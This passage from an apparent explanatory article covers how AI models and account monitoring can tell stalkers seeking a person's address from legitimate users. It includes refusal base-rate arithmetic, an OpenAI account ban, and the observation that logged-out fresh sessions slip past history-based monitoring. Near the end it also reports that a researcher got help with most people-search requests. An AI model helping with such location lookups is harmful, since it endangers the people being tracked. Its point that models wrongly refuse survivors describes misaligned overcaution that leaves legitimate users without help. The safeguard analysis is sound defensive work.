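A model can do better than these averages if it has more information about the request. A stated motive is easy to invent, but the model can compare it with what the user asks next. If a user says he has a parcel for Tolliver and then asks when she usually leaves for work, the question doesn't fit the motive he gave.

A user's earlier messages can reveal more than a reason given on request, because the user may have written them before thinking about how the request would look. Someone who has spent an hour complaining that a woman won't answer his calls probably shouldn't get her address. But an abuser and a survivor may both write about an ex-partner, threats or a restraining order. If the model reacts to those words alone, it will refuse the person it should be most careful to help. It has to work out who wants contact and who wants to avoid it, often in the kind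 of long conversation where Anthropic's reviewers found that judgments got worse.

The number of targets is easier to use than the reason for the search, because software can count names without understanding motives. It is also harder to fake, since someone who wants 500 addresses has to request them all.

### What account monitoring can catch

Monitoring a whole account can expose a long list of names that a user has spread over many conversations. It could also reveal that a user reworded a refused request several times, or asked about one woman's employer, town and relatives in separate conversations.

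Counting repeated refusals from the same account can also reduce the base-rate problem. Suppose each of the 100,000 lookups in the example came from a different account, and every user asked three times in different words. If the model's errors were independent, it would refuse all three attempts from about 73 of the harmful accounts and only 12 of the legitimate ones. Most of those 85 accounts would deserve a human reviewer's attention, compared with only one in 57 of the original refusals. In practice, a model that misunderstands a survivor once will probably misunderstand her again, so the gain would be smaller. The other 27 harmful users would also have received an answer at least once.

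Besides the model's own refusals, Anthropic uses real-time checks and later investigation, which its published refusal rates don't include. The protection in its products may therefore be better than those rates suggest, though Anthropic doesn't publish how many people-search lookups the extra measures catch.

In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts whose users had debugged code for a surveillance tool that searched social media for human-rights protests. It attributed the accounts to China. Hussain points out that OpenAI has released little detail about whether automated classifiers helped to find the accounts. The users had also written sales pitches for the tool and translated protest announcements, so they left far more evidence than someone who asks for one address.

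Monitoring only works when there is a history to examine. Hussain made every request while logged out, in a new session with no memory, and still got help with most of them. A stalker who opens a new account and asks one ordinary question leaves the company with almost as little to examine.
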